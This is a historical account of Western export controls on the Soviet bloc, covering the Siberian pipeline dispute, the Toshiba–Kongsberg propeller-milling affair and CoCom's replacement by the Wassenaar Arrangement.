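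Through the second programme, the Soviet Union bought equipment in bulk for its production lines, legally where possible and otherwise through front companies and smugglers. American analysts counted more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some of them not subject to export controls. Illegal purchases in one year of the early 1970s included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces. The analysts also identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions. The State Committee for Science and Technology asked the intelligence services to get what it could not obtain openly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

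One of the most successful smugglers was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point reportedly ran more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 he tried to ship seven large VAX computers, which were valuable for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized most of the shipment, but some got through.

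A National Academies panel asked to review American export controls studied this material, including classified intelligence, and published its conclusions in 1987. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* called the Farewell papers a remarkable record but warned that their authors may have exaggerated their successes to impress superiors. The panel also objected to treating every loss as a failure of export controls. Espionage was the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, and no licensing system stops a spy from copying secret radar documents. The bulk purchases of dual-use equipment are more useful for judging CoCom, because customs officers and licensing officials could in principle have prevented the illegal ones.

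Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of export control. The share was about the same in the late 1970s as in the early 1980s, when controls were stricter. This shows that the embargo was porous, but not that it was useless, because the figure leaves out everything the collectors failed to get. They met only about a third of their requests each year, in whole or in part. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reported that the Soviet Union was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally. This evidence suggests that the controls raised Soviet costs and caused delays, though nobody knew how long they held up any particular weapon.

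### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

In its 1985 paper, the Defense Department estimated that the West's overall lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, and attributed this largely to Soviet acquisition of Western equipment. American analysts traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals, and one Soviet microprocessor, a modified copy of the Intel 8080A, even carried the American part number. But the Department gave no calculation to support its two estimates of the lead, and it published them while campaigning for tighter controls.

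Other estimates are hard to reconcile with these. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, a Defense Department official, put the American lead at two to five years. This is consistent with a lead of 10–12 years shortly before only if the two figures measured different things, such as technology in general and microelectronics in particular. The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap. Microelectronics may have been an exception to that average. The size of the lead also depends on whether one counts from the first working Soviet sample or from reliable mass production, which often came much later.

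The Defense Department also sponsored the only major attempt to estimate the value of denying export licences. Military and technical experts reviewed about 2,000 applications, mostly ones the United States had rejected in 1983 and 1984, and identified 79 that involved militarily important technology. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years and cost NATO a similar amount in extra defence spending. The National Academies panel found this unconvincing because the experts had in effect assumed, without checking, that the Soviet Union could not have got the same technology elsewhere and would have been able to use it.

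The British economist Philip Hanson judged only that the embargo "probably" constrained the Soviet military, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### Denial or inability to absorb

Gustafson explained the Soviet lag differently. He argued that imported technology has lasting effects only if the buyer can make it work, spread it beyond a few showcase factories and build on it. Soviet civilian industry was bad at all three. Managers had quotas to meet, and installing a new process put that year's output at risk. Secrecy kept research institutes apart from one another and from the factories. Some Western experts estimated that every rouble of imported equipment needed about five more in supporting investment and training. Gustafson thought these internal obstacles held back Soviet technology far more than even the strictest Western embargo could have.

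The best evidence for Gustafson's view comes from industries whose backwardness an embargo cannot explain, because the West denied them little. The Soviet Union bought large amounts of Western equipment for its chemical industry in the 1950s and 1960s and for its car industry in the 1960s and 1970s. Output often improved, but Gustafson found no visible gain in these industries' ability to innovate, and sometimes a loss.

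Export controls may still account for some of the difference in military technology. Gustafson himself thought the case for controls was clear in the defence sector, where engineers were good and projects had first call on people and materials, so the Soviet Union learned quickly from foreign examples. If the Defense Department was right about microelectronics, that industry also absorbed a great deal of foreign technology. The strongest form of the argument that the Soviet Union absorbed such technology poorly would then fail for the technology that CoCom's members most wanted to protect.

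The two explanations are also hard to separate because the embargo made it harder for Soviet factories to absorb the technology they did obtain. Even American firms setting up their own foreign subsidiaries, with every process detail available, needed considerable time and care to reproduce a product in quantity. A Soviet factory with a smuggled machine could not count on the manufacturer for training, spare parts or repairs. If the machine stood idle or produced poor chips, Soviet management, the embargo or both may have been to blame. Separating these causes would require comparing similar Soviet factories that received the same equipment with and without the seller's help, and the American studies of the period contain no such comparison. The Defense Department expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, and the microelectronics gap to widen as a result.

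If the Soviet Union's main obstacle was absorbing Western technology, controls were useful only for a narrow range of items, such as advanced chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments, and a longer list would mostly annoy the allies. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* came close to that position. It supported controls agreed with other suppliers and said the American system was in danger of "overcorrecting".

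### The Siberian pipeline, 1981–82

The largest dispute of these years concerned goods that CoCom did not embargo. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas from western Siberia to Western Europe. European banks financed it, European firms supplied pipe and compressors, and the Soviet Union would repay the loans from gas sales. The Reagan administration feared that the project would earn Moscow hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on Soviet gas. European governments expected it to bring orders for struggling industries and provide an alternative to Middle Eastern oil.

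CoCom's list included some oil and gas equipment, such as computerised pipeline controls and seismic instruments, but for reasons unrelated to energy. Seismic equipment, for example, also helps to find submarines. The list did not include the turbines that drove the pipeline's compressors, so the United States could not veto their sale. Adding them required the consent of the governments whose firms were selling them, so the United States turned to its own law instead.

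On 29 December 1981, two weeks after the Polish government imposed martial law with Soviet backing, President Reagan suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union and extended the controls on oil and gas equipment. This stopped General Electric from supplying rotors, the central moving part of the turbines, to the three European firms assembling the turbines: AEG-Kanis in West Germany, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown in Britain. But the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique could also make the rotors, under a licence from General Electric. Reagan blocked this on 18 June 1982 by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even where they had signed their contracts before the ban.

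The Europeans objected that the United States was claiming authority over companies in their countries and breaking contracts already in force. They also pointed out that Reagan was restricting European engineers' sales to the Soviet Union even though he had lifted the embargo on American grain sales there in April 1981. The European Community protested formally in August.

Several governments then ordered their firms to disobey. On 2 August Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act, a 1980 law written to resist foreign claims of this kind, to forbid John Brown and three other companies from complying with the American ban. Margaret Thatcher, otherwise Reagan's closest ally in Europe, supported the order. On 23 August France legally compelled Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the compressors it had built. Italy told Nuovo Pignone to honour its contract,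 and West Germany encouraged its firms to do the same. A Dutch court in The Hague ordered the subsidiary of another American company to deliver seismic equipment.

The firms could not obey both sides, and they shipped. Washington responded by cutting them off from American goods and technology, starting with Dresser France and its French customer Creusot-Loire on 26 August. It soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment, because a complete ban would also have hurt the firms' American suppliers and partners. On 13 November Reagan lifted the pipeline controls. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their energy and credit dealings with the Soviet bloc and to strengthen CoCom, but France denied being party to any bargain. Soviet gas began to flow through the pipeline to France in early 1984.

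The United States had often stopped allied sales of computers by refusing re-export licences, and allied governments had usually tolerated this. In the pipeline dispute, however, they were publicly defending large contracts for unlisted goods against a demand that applied retroactively. The United States could use its law to threaten a European firm with the loss of its American suppliers, but the firm's own government could threaten it too, and had local police and courts to enforce its orders. To prevail, Washington would have had to keep punishing major companies in four allied countries over a project it had failed to persuade those countries to oppose. It has since returned to extraterritorial controls to restrict chipmaking equipment.

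Compliance with American re-export rules was uneven. The National Academies panel found that about 90 per cent by value of re-export applications to the Commerce Department came from American-headquartered companies and their foreign affiliates. Sales within these companies made up only 30 to 40 per cent of American exports. The panel inferred that independent foreign companies either did not know the rules or took them lightly. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce the rules.

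### Strengthening CoCom, 1982–86

Efforts to strengthen CoCom began before the pipeline dispute reached its height. At the Ottawa summit in July 1981, Reagan asked the allies to cooperate more closely on technology, and CoCom then held its first high-level meeting in more than twenty years. In February 1982 a British minister told Parliament that there had been "unanimous agreement on the steps to be taken", though Hansard (1982) does not record what the steps were. Senior officials met again in April 1983 and February 1985. Strengthening CoCom was far more popular than the pipeline controls, and Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that most commentators thought it was a good idea.

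According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, CoCom members gradually loosened their controls up to 1979 because Soviet industry could make more of the listed goods, countries outside CoCom had begun to supply them, and détente had opened markets. The 1982–83 review included an effort to reverse this trend. At the February 1985 meeting, members replaced the large periodic review with a rolling one, dividing the lists into four segments and studying each once every four years (Hansard (1985)). This spread out the work, which by then required more technical expertise. Members also brought in military advisers on certain technologies.

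Computers took the longest to settle. The members reached an accord in 1984, six years after the failed proposal on array processors, and the United States published its version on 31 December. The list gained separate entries for software and telecommunications switching, so it covered more of the know-how that made hardware useful. The accord also set standards for judging whether a computer had been toughened for use in the field, and machines built to military specifications had little chance of approval. In exchange for the tighter controls the United States wanted, the members lifted controls on some computers embedded in other equipment. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a trade press article, described a dispute that soon arose over that concession. Under one reading of the definition, no computers would have qualified, because manufacturers did not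 build equipment in the way the text assumed.

Soviet buyers could still turn to Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan, all important sources of technology outside CoCom, and officials worried about Singapore, India and Brazil as well. The United States negotiated bilateral arrangements with several non-members, which promised varying degrees of cooperation. Amendments to the Export Administration Act in 1985 allowed the United States to offer countries that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's the same easier licensing as members. The same year, Reagan had the Defense Department help review applications to export selected products to 15 non-member countries he considered possible routes to the Soviet bloc. Applications for these countries took longer and failed slightly more often. Switzerland already required its firms to follow the country of origin's rules when they re-exported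 imported goods, and Sweden's seizures in the VAX case showed that a neutral government would sometimes act against smugglers.

While tightening controls on the Soviet bloc, the members relaxed those on China, which the United States had come to see as a counterweight to Moscow. In late 1985 they reversed the China differential of the 1950s by letting each member license a wide range of goods to China without asking CoCom first. The National Academies panel found that two-thirds of the individual licence applications in one sample were for items in this range, most of them bound for friendly countries.

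Judging by that figure, American officials seem to have taken little from Bucy's advice to concentrate on what mattered. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in the 1981 fiscal year to 122,606 in 1985, partly because a customs campaign called Operation Exodus had alerted small exporters to rules they had never heard of. Licensing officers spent about as long on less sensitive goods as on more sensitive ones. An American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel that his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs". Meanwhile, between 1982 and 1984, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm supplied the Soviet Union with embargoed machines for milling submarine propellers without the authorities noticing.

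## 1981–1988: The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

The Japanese firm was Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba held just over half the shares. The Norwegian firm was Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned arms maker that also built computer controls for machine tools. Both lied to their own governments about what they were selling, so CoCom never considered the sale. When the sale became public in 1987, it caused the most bitter quarrel over export controls since the one over the Siberian pipeline.

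### Eight machines for Leningrad

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988) describes how the order began in Moscow in the autumn of 1979, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, found Toshiba Machine. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki, partly because it traded with Vietnam, so Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, the large trading house C. Itoh, took over the deal. The Soviet side insisted on controls from Kongsberg, which had recently won a large order from a factory at Volgodonsk, and told both firms that it wanted better equipment than CoCom's rules permitted.

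*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) lists five contracts signed in 1981. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with servicing and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg sold Tekmashimport the control equipment and a service agreement. Under a third contract, Kongsberg sent the controls to Japan, where Toshiba Machine fitted them before shipment. The last two contracts provided a finder's fee for Wako Koeki. Each machine stood two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg's share of the business was worth about $2 million. By mid-1984, all four machines were at the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad.

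In 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four smaller propeller machines, also for Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what the firm declared in each case and what it sent:

| | First sale (1981) | Second sale (1983) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Four, model MBP-110 | Four, MF series |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Axes controlled at once | Nine | Five |
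| What the papers described | A simpler model, the TDP 70/110 | Drilling machines |

An axis is one direction in which a machine can slide or turn its cutting tool or the workpiece. Under CoCom's rules at the time, members could sell the Soviet bloc control units that steered two axes at once. Units that steered three needed special permission, and those that steered more were banned. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to export a two-axis machine that did not appear in its sales brochures, and named an electric power utility in Leningrad as the user. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was exporting the NC-2000, a control unit it had designed to stay within CoCom's limits, but the units it supplied under that name could steer nine axes.

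MITI's inspectors did not question the application, and nobody noticed that a different machine left the port. Customs officers in Japan and Norway had no means of examining such equipment, so they relied on the exporters' papers. The deception was not discreet, since Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install them. According to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*, Toshiba later hired a New York law firm to investigate, and the firm's report described secretive meetings, stifled whistle-blowers and burned records. Some Japanese newspapers alleged that a MITI official had written a memo advising Toshiba Machine on how to get round the rules.

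Small dealers did most of the known smuggling to the Soviet bloc, routing goods through third countries and taking a large profit. In this case, two established manufacturers shipped directly to the customer at ordinary prices. Wicken's account suggests why Kongsberg did so. The division that made its controls had hardly ever turned a profit and was close to collapse in 1981. It was good at making controls for complicated machines, but CoCom's rules kept it from selling those in the East, and larger competitors dominated the market for simple ones. Many Norwegian engineers also thought the embargo existed to protect American industry. Bernard Green, the British sales manager who signed the export applications, said that Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had kept to the rules.

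### Propellers and submarine detection

Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, but sound travels far through it. Ira Dyer, an ocean engineer, told the *New York Times* that listeners off Virginia could hear one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar. The United States had therefore built its defences against Soviet submarines around listening. By the mid-1970s, it and its allies ran 22 listening stations connected to chains of underwater microphones. Around 1977, a cable of microphones in the Pacific detected a submarine 6,000 kilometres away. The US Navy used such systems to follow Soviet missile submarines, protect its own, and prepare to defend convoys across the Atlantic.

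A propeller makes noise in two main ways. As a blade turns, it can lower the pressure in the water beside it enough to form bubbles of vapour, which then collapse with a crack, a process called cavitation. The blades also cut repeatedly through the uneven wake of the hull and fins, which produces a steady tone. Swept-back blades can reduce the noise because they work better in the uneven wake and let the propeller turn more slowly.

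Such a blade twists in three dimensions, and the shipyard has to cut it accurately. A foundry casts the propeller roughly to shape, and a machine or a craftsman then removes the surplus metal. A cutter steered along only two axes at once cannot follow the twist, but one steered along five or more can tilt as it moves to stay at the right angle to the surface. This leaves a smoother blade that is closer to the design. The machine can also cut the next blade to the same shape, which is hard to do by hand.

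John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow for 17 years until his arrest in 1985, had probably made the Soviet navy realize how badly it needed quieter propellers. His information showed how well the United States could track Soviet submarines, and Wrubel presents the search for milling machines as a result.

### The informer's letter

In December 1985 Kumagai wrote to CoCom and described the sale. He had lost his job at Wako Koeki, and Japanese officials said that he had first demanded money from the companies for his silence. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the case together from a series of clues. King's College London points out that the two accounts are compatible.

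CoCom informed Japan, whose first inquiry found nothing. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by an analyst who worked on the case, gives a chronology of what followed. It was published in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal. In the first half of 1986, the United States made a formal complaint based on early intelligence, and Japan denied the allegations. Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, took fuller evidence to the Japanese government that December, but Tokyo rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. American officials raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987, and Japan denied the allegations again in the following weeks.

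Norway was sceptical too. Its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had proved wrong. Even a senior official in the US Defense Department insisted at first that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean. But on 27 February 1987 Norway's chief prosecutor ordered a police investigation, which confirmed the main American claim within about two months. Japan reopened its inquiry in April, after the American press had begun to report the case. On 30 April, 16 months after Kumagai wrote his letter, Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence.

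The affair became public when it did partly because of a dispute in Washington over export controls. Congress was considering amendments that would have lifted controls on about 40 per cent of controlled goods and reduced the Pentagon's say over exports to other CoCom countries. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who had led the campaign for tighter controls, testified against the changes on 12 March and told Congress that firms in two CoCom countries had gravely damaged American security. The firms' names soon reached the *Washington Times*, and Wicken judges that they probably came from Perle's own office. Perle asked why the United States should trust Japan and Norway with American goods if they could not keep watch over their own technology.

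### Prosecutions and reform in Japan and Norway

On 15 May 1987 the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for a year. It also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to them for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. These dates come from a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). King's College London cites an estimate that the ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, far more than the two sales had brought in. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, and the chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned on 1 July, although Toshiba maintained that it had known nothing about the sales.

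Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine officials in late May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave both men suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, a tiny fraction of the contracts' $28 million value. The criminal penalties were the weakest part of Japan's response.

Parliament had already changed that law in September 1987. It raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, which also gave prosecutors more time to bring charges, and let the government ban an offender from exporting for up to three years instead of one. More fundamentally, the amendments let MITI restrict exports for reasons of international security. Japan had belonged to CoCom for some 35 years by then, but the law had previously allowed restrictions only for economic reasons, according to the National Academies.

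MITI also increased its licensing officers from ten to fifteen, planned to more than double its inspectors to 80, and set up a council that met weekly to examine exports of advanced computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba introduced a compliance programme for strategic exports, the first in Japan, and other large companies began checking their own sales. The Japanese and American navies agreed to work together on submarine detection.

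Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its new Moscow office, and ended the firm's business with the Warsaw Pact. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, so prosecutors charged Green with giving the trade ministry false information. The time limit for prosecuting export offences was two years, and it ran out on 4 June, just as the police were finishing their first investigation. That December, parliament passed a new export control act that allowed prison terms of up to five years and gave prosecutors ten years to bring a case. The government also promised more licensing staff and random checks of companies' records.

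The United States pressed Norway to show that it could handle the matter itself, so Norwegian police examined all of Kongsberg's sales of controls to the Soviet Union since 1974. They reported in October that the sales of 112 of 141 units had broken CoCom's rules. That figure exaggerates the harm, though the violations were still serious for a company owned by a NATO government. Many of the units controlled three axes, and Western governments routinely approved exports of that type when a firm asked, but Kongsberg had not asked. Others dated from before 1976, when CoCom's members had not yet agreed on what the rules meant. Wicken counts 17 units that gave the Soviet Union technology CoCom clearly meant to withhold, including the four for Toshiba's nine-axis machines.

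### Congress and the 1988 trade act

Ten US House members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Senator Jesse Helms spoke of a "pattern of betrayal". In June the House voted 415 to 1 for action against the companies. The Senate voted 78 to 19 against permanently banning their products. It instead adopted Senator Jake Garn's proposal to bar both firms, their parents and their affiliates from the American market and from federal contracts for two to five years, and to ask for compensation. The proposal also covered any foreign company that made a similar sale in future.

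Much of the anger was about trade. The United States was running a large deficit with Japan, and many in Congress thought that American allies spent too little on defence while their exporters took American markets. Wicken describes an unusual coalition in which supporters of strict export controls voted with protectionists, who wanted to keep Japanese goods out, and with export promoters, who hoped to use the affair to open the Japanese market. Norway's exports did not threaten American industry, but it was caught up in a dispute that was largely about Japan.

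The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. Many American companies, including IBM, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, lobbied against them because they depended on Toshiba for parts. Toshiba was Apple's only source for the printer for its desktop publishing system. Toshiba also employed about 4,000 people in the United States.

New allegations in August 1987 complicated Toshiba's defence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found evidence that the parent company had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The CIA called the evidence strong but not conclusive. Japan investigated and denied any wrongdoing, and Colin Powell, then at the National Security Council, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced. *The Toshiba Case*, an analyst's account, reports that officials complained that the agency should report only what it could prove in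 court. Intelligence services can rarely meet that standard, so an ally can usually deny a violation unless its own police investigate.

Congress passed the sanctions in August 1988 as part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, in a much milder form than Garn had originally proposed. For three years the United States barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and federal agencies could not buy from those firms or their parents, with exceptions for defence needs and existing contracts. The import ban did not cover the parent companies, so Toshiba kept its American consumer market.

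### How much damage did the machines do?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. By this estimate, the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to restore its ability to find Soviet submarines. Others put the cost at $10 billion, and King's College London reports claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Helms said that NATO could now hear a Soviet submarine from only 10 miles away, down from 200. People in Washington often claimed that the new propellers had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level.

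A hundredfold range suggests that nobody could reliably calculate the cost. Some of the people supplying figures also had a stake in defense budgets. *The Toshiba Case* recounts that many in the Defense Department leaked intelligence on the sale to argue for large increases in spending on submarines and on ways of detecting them. Between 1983 and 1987, the United States spent or budgeted $15 billion for research on new detection systems. Most of that money cannot have been a response to the sale, which Washington began to uncover only in 1986.

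Soviet submarines had been growing quieter for years before the Toshiba machines arrived. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that small improvements since the late 1960s had halved the noise roughly every three years. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without any breakthrough. The Soviet navy also introduced several new classes of submarine between 1981 and 1985, with better hulls, coatings and machinery, and much of their design must have preceded the machines' arrival. Propellers are only one source of noise, and Wicken infers from Norwegian military assessments that machinery was the main one in nuclear submarines.

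US Navy officials disagreed about the cause of the Soviet advances. John Lehman, the navy secretary, blamed Walker's spying. Melvyn Paisley, one of his assistant secretaries, told Congress that most of the advances were neither stolen nor bought from the United States, though he made exceptions for acoustics and production technology. An American specialist in submarine warfare told the *Washington Post* that the breakthrough was in designing the propellers, not milling them.

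The best evidence that the machines made a quick difference was an observation that American politicians repeated in 1987. US submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat into port, and it was considerably quieter when it later returned to sea. A new propeller could explain this, since a shipyard can replace one without rebuilding the submarine. But yards also overhaul machinery and mountings while a boat is in port, which could also have made it quieter.

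Sales by a French company weaken the high estimates further. Between 1974 and 1976 Ratier-Forest, later called Forest-Line, supplied machines for milling ship propellers, propeller models and turbine blades to a shipyard in Kiev and to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, which later received Toshiba's machines. The French machines had Kongsberg controls and moved five axes at once. Kongsberg provided ten more five-axis controls for Forest-Line machines in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union could therefore mill complex propellers at the Baltic Shipyard years before it dealt with Toshiba.

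American officials first thought that the Soviet navy used Toshiba's nine-axis machines for submarine propellers. By June 1987 they believed that it used the five-axis machines for submarines and the larger nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. If so, the French sales matter more, because a French firm had already supplied the critical capability.

Toshiba and Kongsberg probably helped the Soviet navy, mainly by letting it make good propellers faster. Norwegian and American experts agreed that Soviet craftsmen could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did, but that this took much time and skill. The Soviet navy had some 300 submarines to equip, so faster machines were clearly useful to it. The sale may have brought forward by some years an improvement that was already under way. The evidence does not support attributing tens of billions of dollars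 in costs to the sale of eight machine tools.

### What the veto could not reach

The transaction veto did not stop the sale because it applied only to exception requests, such as Britain's for the Serpukhov computers. Toshiba Machine's paperwork described a two-axis machine, which needed no exception, so MITI had no request to send to Paris. If Japan had requested an exception for the real machine, the other members would almost certainly have refused. American re-export rules did not apply either, because the equipment contained no American goods or technology.

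The controls therefore depended on officials in Tokyo and Oslo. Japan had about ten people to oversee some 200,000 export licences a year, and Norway had six officials in its licensing office. The United States employed 620 people, but that figure includes inspection and enforcement as well as licensing. MITI had sole charge of Japanese export licensing and was also responsible for promoting industry. It had earlier let a Japanese shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union a floating dock that could lift 80,000 tonnes, despite a warning from Japan's Defence Agency that the Soviet navy could use it.

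CoCom could not make up for weak national enforcement. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, and its enforcement subcommittee only exchanged information.

The French sales reveal another weakness. No one has identified false papers in them. France did not submit the sales to CoCom because it read the list more narrowly than the United States and Britain, which held that the embargo covered the whole package. The members discussed the disagreement in 1976 without settling it.

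The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, lost a Soviet order for ten metal-forming presses this way in 1976, although its government followed CoCom's procedure. The US government first refused the company an export licence, then relented because a French firm could supply the presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom refused because France would not admit that its firms had sold comparable machines. Investigators found that they had sold them without asking CoCom. The Soviet Union got its presses anyway, and Wrubel cites the case as an example of how easily members could evade the rules.

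### Did the punishment strengthen CoCom?

Japan and Norway improved their enforcement after 1987, and their new laws and inspectors addressed the faults that had let the sale through. CoCom's members held a special meeting in July 1987 and agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement. The United States then began talks with each member about its national system. Earlier that year, a National Academies report had strengthened the campaign in Washington to loosen American controls, but the affair stalled it, as Multinational Monitor observed.

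The allies also behaved very differently than they had in 1982, when several of them ordered firms to defy the United States and ship equipment for the Siberian pipeline. This time Japan and Norway punished the exporters, which had deceived their own governments. The allies had never agreed to embargo pipeline turbines, but nobody in Tokyo or Oslo argued that nine-axis propeller machines should go to a Soviet shipyard. American pressure was much more effective when the United States asked allies to enforce a rule they already accepted.

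American pressure produced the reforms, especially in Japan, which acted only after repeated approaches from Washington and a public scandal. Both firms had a lot to lose in the United States. Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales there, and Kongsberg hoped to sell its Penguin missile to the US Navy. Washington would have had far less influence over a company with no American business, and CoCom itself had no influence over companies.

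The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the sanctions themselves. Japan changed its law in September 1987 and Norway that December, while Congress was still arguing about the trade bill. When the bill passed, its main effects were to punish firms that their own governments had already dealt with and to warn others.

The administration argued that mandatory penalties could make enforcement worse. CoCom relied on governments to investigate their own exporters, and a government would have less reason to do so if its findings led Congress to shut those exporters out of the American market. Norway's police had found more than a hundred breaches that Washington had not known about, and a less conscientious ally might decide it was safer not to investigate. But Japan had been slow to investigate before it faced the prospect of sanctions, and had accepted Toshiba's word. Fear of losing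 the American market also gave companies a reason to police themselves, which CoCom had never given them.

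## 1989–1996: The end of CoCom and the negotiation of Wassenaar

CoCom's members had better national enforcement after the Toshiba affair, but in 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and their successors wanted Western trade and investment. The members first took goods off the control list, then took countries off the list of embargoed destinations, and in 1994 closed the organisation.

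### The core list and the first departures

In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush approved a proposal to replace CoCom's industrial list with a shorter "core list", limited to the dual-use items that members still wanted to keep from embargoed countries for security reasons. The other members accepted most of the proposal in June. They dropped 30 items outright and partly freed another 12, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*.

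In 1991 and 1992, the American military led a review of which technologies still needed protecting. Stephen Hadley, who was an assistant secretary of defense during the review, described it at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000). The reviewers looked for "gap closing" technologies, meaning those that would let the Soviet Union catch up with American forces in some respect. Hadley recalled that choosing the criterion was the hardest part, and that the review produced a much shorter list. Bucy's panel had urged a similar focus on essentials in 1976, without success.

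In December 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the members adopted criteria for releasing countries from the embargo. They released Hungary in May 1992. The following month they accepted an American proposal for a Cooperation Forum with the countries of Eastern and Central Europe and the former Soviet Union. It first met that November to discuss standards for export controls, technical help in setting them up, and access to more advanced goods for reforming countries. The members had eased China's terms during the 1980s, but they stopped doing so after the Tiananmen Square massacre in June 1989.

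Each cut also narrowed the reach of the transaction veto. The US government reviewed about 120,000 dual-use licences a year in the mid-1980s and 27,000 in 1993, and expected about 16,000 in 1994. These figures are only a rough measure of how far controls had shrunk, because they include licences outside CoCom.

### Closing CoCom before its successor was ready

By 1993 Western governments were trying to help Russia's economic reforms while still targeting the country with their embargo. At their Vancouver summit that April, President Yeltsin complained to President Clinton that CoCom was harming reform and hindering a partnership with the West. In mid-1993 the United States proposed a new organisation to its allies, as Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state for international security, told a Senate subcommittee the next year (Davis (1994), in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes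 in the Post-Cold War World*).

The 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed that by 31 March 1994 they would phase out CoCom and start its successor. CoCom closed on time, but the talks on a successor continued for more than two years afterward. At a meeting in Wassenaar in March 1994, the members agreed to keep using CoCom's control lists in the meantime, with each government applying them at its own discretion.

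The transaction veto therefore ended on 31 March 1994, well before the Wassenaar Arrangement existed. CoCom's list outlived it.

### What the United States wanted and the allies refused

American officials wanted the new organisation to deal with a different problem. Iraq had built up a large arsenal before the Gulf War of 1991, and CoCom had largely ignored states such as Iraq, Iran and Libya. Davis listed four aims:

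- to keep arms and sensitive technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea;
- to draw Russia and other former Soviet states into controlling their own exports;
- to coordinate controls on sales of conventional arms, which no multilateral body yet did;
- to end the disadvantage to American exporters when Washington restricted a sale and its allies did not.

The last of these is the problem of undercutting. The United States already refused to sell many items to Iran, and its firms were losing orders to allied competitors.

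The Clinton administration wanted members to exchange detailed information, consult one another and act together when a sale looked dangerous. It sought advance notice of sensitive sales so that other governments could object in time. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified at the 2000 hearing that the administration had also "repeatedly" proposed a veto in various forms in 1993 and 1994.

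The allies rejected every version of the veto. Reinsch explained that the military threat to Europe that had once justified it was gone, and that European governments suspected Washington would use a veto to enforce its own sanctions, such as those on Iran and Cuba. They also doubted that the United States would respect a veto of one of its own sales. Old disputes in CoCom probably deepened these suspicions, since Reinsch said they had left a mistrust that hampered work on its successor.

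The United States did not get a general rule of advance notice either. Members of the new organisation would instead report sales and refusals afterwards. More than a year after the organisation began operating, France and Russia still opposed going beyond exchanges of information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary*.

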